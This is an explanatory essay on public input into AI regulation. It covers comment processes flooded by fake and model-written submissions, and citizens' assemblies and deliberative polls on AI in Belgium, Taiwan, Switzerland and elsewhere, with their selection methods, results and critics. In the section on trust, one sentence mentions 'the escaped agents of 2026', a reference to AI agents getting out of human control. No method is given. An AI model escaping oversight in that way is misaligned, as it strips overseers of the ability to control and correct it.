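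Publishing a reply to comments is cheaper than holding longer consultations and would probably do more. The agency can group the comments by argument instead of answering each letter, say which ones changed the text, and explain why it rejected the others. A reader should be able to follow a change from the first draft to the final rule and see who proposed it. This would also show whether officials accept company arguments more often than equally good ones from elsewhere.

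Mass submissions make this harder. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had produced about 8.5 million of them in support of the repeal, many in the names of real people who hadn't agreed. A single college student had generated more than 7 million opposing it.

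Language models have made fake public comments harder to spot. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used an early model to send 1,001 comments to a government website about a health programme in Idaho. These made up more than half of all the comments, and people he tested on a sample couldn't tell the computer-written ones from the rest. He then told the agency and withdrew them.

Banning AI-written comments would be a mistake, even if an agency could detect them. A nurse may use ChatGPT to describe her experience in clear English, and that doesn't make her evidence worse. Officials should instead stop treating the number of comments as a guide to public opinion, which surveys measure much better. One comment with a new fact should count for more than a million copies of the same paragraph. Agencies can still confirm email addresses, ask organised campaigns who funded them, and make it an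 offence to use somebody else's name.

Aaronson and Moreno suggest that governments use language models to summarise large numbers of comments. That would help a small office, but a summary may leave out the one unusual comment that matters most, so staff should also read a random sample and every comment the model marks as unique. They should also consider who makes the model, because an agency that asks Gemini to summarise complaints about Google would be relying on the company it is supposed to regulate.

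## Do citizens' assemblies make AI oversight better or more trusted?

A **citizens' assembly** is a group of residents, chosen by weighted lottery, who hear evidence, discuss it for several days and make recommendations. The lottery is meant to avoid a problem with consultations, where people decide for themselves whether to take part. The discussion is meant to give members time to think, since people who answer polls have often spent only seconds on the question. Governments, universities and companies have used assemblies or similar exercises to ask the public about AI.

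### From a letter to a recommendation

Belgium held a citizens' panel on AI in early 2024, while chairing the meetings of EU ministers. Its foreign ministry, FPS Foreign Affairs, chose the topic and ran the panel. According to the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union's *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), the organisers wrote to 16,200 people picked at random. About 7% (1,170) volunteered, and the organisers drew 60 of them by lot. They offered each participant €320, childcare and, for those living far away, a hotel room, because otherwise mainly people with money and free time would have come.

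The panel met for three weekends. On the first, participants tried out 15 uses of AI and questioned experts. On the second, they discussed subjects such as work, defence and the climate in small groups. These were run by facilitators, whose job includes stopping confident people from doing all the talking. On the third, experts commented on the participants' draft, and the participants voted on each of its nine messages.

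A good assembly hears from experts who disagree. If someone from an AI lab says ten days is long enough to test a model, participants should also hear from an evaluator who thinks it isn't, and question both. Afterwards, whoever commissioned the assembly should reply in writing to each recommendation and give reasons for any they reject.

A **deliberative poll** uses the same random selection, briefing and discussion as a citizens' assembly, but participants fill in a survey before and after instead of writing recommendations. This allows organizers to involve thousands of people and compare them with a control group. Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, objects that such polls record what citizens think but don't let them do the harder task of working out proposals together.

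### How the lottery corrects for who volunteers

Suppose 30% of a region's adults have a degree, but 600 of the 1,000 people who volunteer for an assembly have one. A simple lottery would give graduates about 60 of the 100 seats. To match the population, the organisers reserve 30 seats for graduates and 70 for everyone else. Each graduate volunteer then has a 5% chance of a seat (30 out of 600), and each other volunteer has a 17.5% chance (70 out of 400).

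In practice, lotteries balance several traits at once, such as age, sex, region and education. Organisers usually set a range for each group because it may be impossible to meet exact targets for every group at once. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 100-person panel in Wisconsin with 40 to 44 Democrats, 40 to 44 Republicans and 12 to 20 undecided voters.

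The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) shows how well a lottery corrected for differences in who volunteered for an assembly in French-speaking Switzerland. The centre, part of a technical university in Lausanne, sent a questionnaire to 7,000 people. Of the 734 who answered, 44.0% had a degree, compared with 49.2% of the 177 who were willing to attend for four days and 37.5% of the final group of 40. People on the political right made up 11.2% of respondents who gave their politics, 6.8% of the volunteers and 8.1% of the final group, so the lottery corrected only part of that gap.

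A lottery can't correct for traits that the organisers don't measure. The Swiss participants voted regularly, and anyone who gives up two weekends to discuss AI is probably more interested in it than a neighbour of the same age and education. Some participants also drop out. Assos and colleagues found that, across 25 American and Canadian assemblies, young people, racial minorities and people with the least education did so more often than others. Organisers can choose substitutes with this in mind. Dropout can also be low, as in Belgium, which lost only three of its 60 participants.

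### What assemblies on AI have produced

Taiwan came closest to turning the public's advice into law. In March 2024 its digital ministry texted 200,000 people and invited about 450 of those who volunteered to spend a day discussing online information in small groups over video. At the time, scammers were using celebrities' faces in fake investment advertisements. Participants strongly supported making platforms verify who pays for an advertisement, and in July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that required this. The government was already under pressure to deal with the scams, so the law might have passed anyway, but the participants were at least discussing a decision that politicians were about to make.

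Meta has paid for several deliberative polls, run with Stanford University. One in 2022 asked more than 6,000 people in 32 countries about bullying in virtual reality. In 2023 Meta asked 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States how AI chatbots should behave. Most accepted that a chatbot could seem human as long as users knew it was AI. Meta chose the topics and was free to ignore the answers.

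The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, has run regular "global dialogues" since 2024, with around 1,000 people at a time from about 70 countries. Participants answer questions online and vote on one another's answers. The dialogues are closer to a detailed poll than to an assembly, because participants don't spend days hearing from experts with opposing views. In 2023, the organisation and Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results and later gave Claude one of these principles, on respecting disability rights.

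The Swiss assembly, held in November 2025, made 20 proposals, including a federal AI office. Universities organised it, so no government had agreed in advance to respond. An assembly in Snohomish County, Washington, had the narrower task of advising the county on how to use AI in its own work. Over three weekends, 40 residents approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. A county can act on such advice without waiting for Congress or persuading a company.

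| Exercise | People | Selection | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium, 2024 | 60 | Letters, then weighted lottery | How should AI develop in Europe? | Nine messages, after the AI Act was agreed |
| Taiwan, 2024 | About 450 | Text messages, then a sample of volunteers | How to deal with false information online? | Support for a rule that became law |
| Meta, 2023 | 1,545 | Samples in four countries | How should chatbots behave? | Advice to Meta |
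| Global dialogues, since 2024 | About 1,000 a round | Online recruitment | What do people want and fear from AI? | Published data |
| French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | 40 | Letters, then weighted lottery | What should be done about AI? | 20 proposals |
| Snohomish County, by November 2026 | 40 | Random selection | How should the county use AI? | 35 recommendations |

### How often do governments follow the advice?

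Ireland's assemblies are the best-known success. A convention of 66 citizens and 33 politicians recommended same-sex marriage, and 62% of voters approved it in a 2015 referendum. A later assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalising abortion, and 66% of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban in 2018. But many of the convention's other recommendations never reached a vote, and 73% of voters rejected its proposal to lower the minimum age for presidents. In 2024 voters also rejected two amendments on family and care that were based on another assembly's recommendations, although the government had changed the wording.

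France's climate convention shows the risk of promising too much. In 2019 and 2020, 150 citizens wrote 149 proposals for cutting greenhouse gas emissions, in a process that cost more than €5 million. President Emmanuel Macron had said he would pass on their proposals "without filter", but he rejected three immediately and his government weakened others. The government counted about 100 as wholly or partly adopted, while the environmental news site Reporterre found that only about 10% had been adopted unchanged. The citizens rated the government's treatment of their work 3.3 out of 10.

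The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published a broader count in 2020. In about three quarters of the 55 cases for which it had data, authorities had carried out more than half of the recommendations. The true share is probably lower, because an authority that ignored its assembly has less reason to track what happened to the recommendations. Such counts also give minor recommendations, such as a new leaflet, the same weight as major ones, such as a new law.

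Ireland's two successes each concerned one question that a referendum could settle, while the French proposals covered much of the economy. This suggests asking an assembly about one pending AI decision, such as when a company must report a near miss, rather than about "the future of AI".

### Who trusts the result?

The Belgian organisers gave participants the same questionnaire before and after the panel. On a five-point scale, average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8, and worry about its development fell from 3.5 to 2.8. Trust in the Belgian government (2.9 to 3.0) and the EU's institutions (3.5 to 3.4) barely changed. Among the political questions, confidence that randomly chosen citizens could develop a vision on complex issues changed most, rising from 3.8 to 4.4.

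The study had no control group, and its sample of 60 people was small. Greater trust in AI is also not a sign that the panel worked, because a good assembly might have left participants more worried if they had learned about the escaped agents of 2026.

Among people who don't take part, support depends largely on what the government does with an assembly's recommendations. The political scientists Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere tested this in a survey experiment with 3,102 people in Belgium. Respondents supported the political system more when politicians consulted a citizens' panel and adopted its recommendations than when politicians decided alone. But when politicians ignored the panel, support was lower than if they had never consulted one. The experiment used invented cases, and in practice many people never hear about an assembly. Participants in the Belgian assembly complained that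 the media had shown little interest in them.

Any rule on AI will also have opponents. Political scientists use the term **losers' consent** for the willingness of people who didn't get their way to accept a decision as legitimate. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, April 2026) tested whether hearing from the other side increases losers' consent.

The researchers recruited 181 Americans online and randomly assigned them to receive an AI interview, a chart of other people's positions, both, or neither. The interview lasted about 45 minutes and covered participants' lives and their views on work. Everyone voted on three proposals, including a $30 minimum wage. After each vote, participants in the chart groups saw the chart and could listen to recordings of the people on it describing their experiences. The researchers showed every participant a result that went against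 their vote, and chose the profiles on the chart to match that result.

Among people who had not done the interview, those who saw the chart trusted the outcome more, by 0.71 standard deviations. The average person who saw it was more trusting than about three quarters of those who didn't. Their willingness to go along with the decision rose about half as much, by 0.34 standard deviations, and the evidence for that was weaker. Their views on the proposals did not measurably change, so they seem to have accepted losing without being persuaded.

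The interview made people feel more heard, but it reduced the chart's effect on trust to about 0.18 standard deviations. Fulay and colleagues suggest that people who had put more into the process may have taken defeat harder. If so, the problem could be worse in assemblies, whose members put in far more than 45 minutes.

The study tested an online tool, not an assembly. Participants didn't hear from experts or talk with one another, and the decisions didn't affect their lives. The comparison groups saw little more than a result that went against them, which makes almost any explanation look good. Other experiments, by Peter Esaiasson and colleagues (2019), found that people's acceptance of a decision depends much more on whether they get the outcome they want than on how the decision is made. AI rules will also create losers among companies, which will probably judge a rule by what it costs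 them.

### Why should everyone else defer to them?

The philosopher Cristina Lafont makes the best-known democratic argument against giving assemblies power. "Empowering the few is hardly ever a way of empowering the many," she writes, in a passage quoted in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (Petit and Oleart, 2026). She argues that participants start out roughly like the public but change their minds as they learn. If they end up disagreeing with the public, their recommendation no longer reflects what most people think. Everyone else is then asked to accept it without having heard the evidence, and can't vote the participants out if it turns out badly.

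Supporters of assemblies reply that people already defer to unelected regulators and judges, who look much less like the population than assembly members do. They also say that everyone has some chance of being chosen for an assembly, whereas few people will ever be invited to a regulator's workshop with AI companies. Lafont would answer that officials are at least part of a chain that leads back to an election.

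Ireland avoided most of the problem by letting all voters decide. Referendums on computing thresholds would be absurd, but elected politicians can make the final decision and publish the assembly's evidence and reasons for others to judge. Lafont herself sees value in assemblies that start a public debate or challenge a policy. Her objection is a good reason not to let an assembly make binding rules, but politicians can still consider its advice.

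Some people want assemblies to do much more. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), an essay written with Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang, suggests that laboratories and governments might prefer to slow AI development together if they could be sure their rivals would too. Evaluators hired by a laboratory can't give its rivals that assurance, so Landemore and Tang propose a global citizens' assembly independent of both companies and governments. A campaign called Citizens' Track on AI also wants citizens to deliberate as part of international AI governance.

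A global assembly might make a slowdown look fairer, but it could not check what runs on a company's chips. Its Chinese members would also need to be free to disagree with their government. The assembly would help most if governments had already agreed to inspections and needed someone to say how much risk was acceptable.

### Who controls the agenda?

Petit and Oleart watched all three weekends of the Belgian panel and concluded that it was "citizenwashing", meaning the organisers used citizens to make existing policy look democratic. They report the speakers came largely from research, consulting and business, and that trade unions and critical digital rights groups were missing. A moderator cut off a participant who asked why speakers on AI in war kept mentioning Ukraine but not Israel. When the organisers thought the early sessions had made participants too critical of AI, they changed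 the speakers for the last weekend.

The organisers say that participants chose the themes and experts answered their questions. An oversight committee also met four times. These are real safeguards, but they don't justify changing the speakers because participants were reaching the wrong conclusions.

The critics' claim that the results mostly repeated EU policy is less convincing. The sixty Belgian participants called monopolies in AI unsustainable and suggested that a robot tax might pay for retraining. The Press Club in Brussels reported that EU policy did not sufficiently reflect their concerns about deepfakes and AI's effect on the environment.

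The timing better supports the charge that the panel was decorative. EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, two months before the panel first met. The organisers also asked for a broad vision instead of specific recommendations, partly because technical details might soon be out of date. At the closing event, a vice-president of the European Commission said that "we should ensure we leave no one behind", according to AGE Platform Europe's *AGE joined citizen debate on artificial intelligence at the BeEU final event*. This was also one of the panel's main messages, and politicians can easily agree with it because it does not commit anyone to action.

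An earlier panel, which the European Commission held on virtual worlds in 2023, had similar problems. The Commission asked 150 people how to make virtual worlds "desirable and fair", which left little room to ask whether the EU should promote them at all. Petit and Oleart say the organisers played a promotional video from the carmaker Renault without presenting another view.

A government can reduce this control by having an independent group choose the speakers, with places for both critics and supporters of the policy. Participants should also be able to call their own witnesses and change the question.

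### Questions for citizens and questions for specialists

AI is harder to explain than same-sex marriage. On the last weekend of the virtual worlds panel, one participant was still asking what the metaverse was. A Belgian participant abstained from a vote because he felt unable to contribute much to the debate. More time and better briefings would help, but three weekends is too short for any assembly to learn to evaluate a frontier model.

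Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, argues that assemblies are suited to saying what a society values and how much risk it will bear, and to reviewing whether officials acted legitimately. Working out what went wrong in an incident needs specialists, because it requires speed, technical knowledge and sometimes access to secret information. An assembly can't be convened in time during an emergency, but it could help set the limits of officials' powers in advance.

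Many decisions have a part for specialists and a part for an assembly. Suppose a regulator is choosing how long outside evaluators should have with a new model before its release. Specialists estimate that evaluators would find 60% of its dangerous abilities in ten days and 80% in forty. The longer test would delay every model by another month, including those that help doctors or fix security flaws. Specialists are the right people to estimate the percentages, but their training doesn't settle whether the extra safety is worth the delay. An assembly could reasonably decide that the longer test is worthwhile only for models that might help with biological weapons.

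The division isn't perfect. Specialists may disagree about the 60% estimate, and whoever presents it can push the assembly towards an answer. Participants therefore need to be told how uncertain the estimate is and to hear from someone who disputes it.

### Tying an assembly to a regulator

After a one-off assembly ends, nobody remains to check what happens to its advice. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports a recommendation that the British government set up a standing assembly on AI and society. Since 2019, a permanent citizens' council in Belgium's German-speaking region has chosen topics for new assemblies and followed up their recommendations with the regional parliament. Brussels has a recurring climate assembly. About 65 residents were due to meet in autumn 2026 for its fourth round, on responsible digital technology, and make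 recommendations to the regional government (Hannaert, 2026, *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles*).

A standing panel for an AI regulator could have 60 members and replace half of them each year. Some members would then remember what the regulator had promised, but nobody would stay long enough to become an insider. The panel should choose some of its own topics, because the regulator will avoid awkward ones if it chooses them all.

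The regulator should also have to answer each recommendation in writing within, say, 90 days. Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that people are more likely to accept rules when they can see who made them, understand the reasons and get a genuine second look. Publishing the reply would help with the first two. A meeting a year later, where assembly members could question officials about what they had done, would help with the third.

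Missing a deadline should have some consequence. The Irish government promised to answer its convention's recommendations within four months but took nearly two years to answer some of them. A missed deadline could automatically trigger a parliamentary hearing, where the head of the regulator would have to explain the delay.

Citizens could also take part when officials review thresholds. Before California's yearly review of the definitions in SB 53, for example, a panel of citizens could say whether it considers missing a dangerous model worse than burdening a harmless one. Specialists would then propose a threshold, and the panel could question them before the state's Department of Technology made its recommendation. This would probably work better than giving one or two citizens seats on a technical committee, where company experts could easily talk over them.

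Fulay and colleagues point out that in-person assemblies can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The Institute for Progress estimates that America's testing centre spends roughly that much on one employee in a year. A large regulator would be spending the money well if it had a real decision to put to the assembly and was prepared to change its mind. An office that still can't test a model should hire an evaluator first, because without one it would have little reliable evidence to show the citizens.
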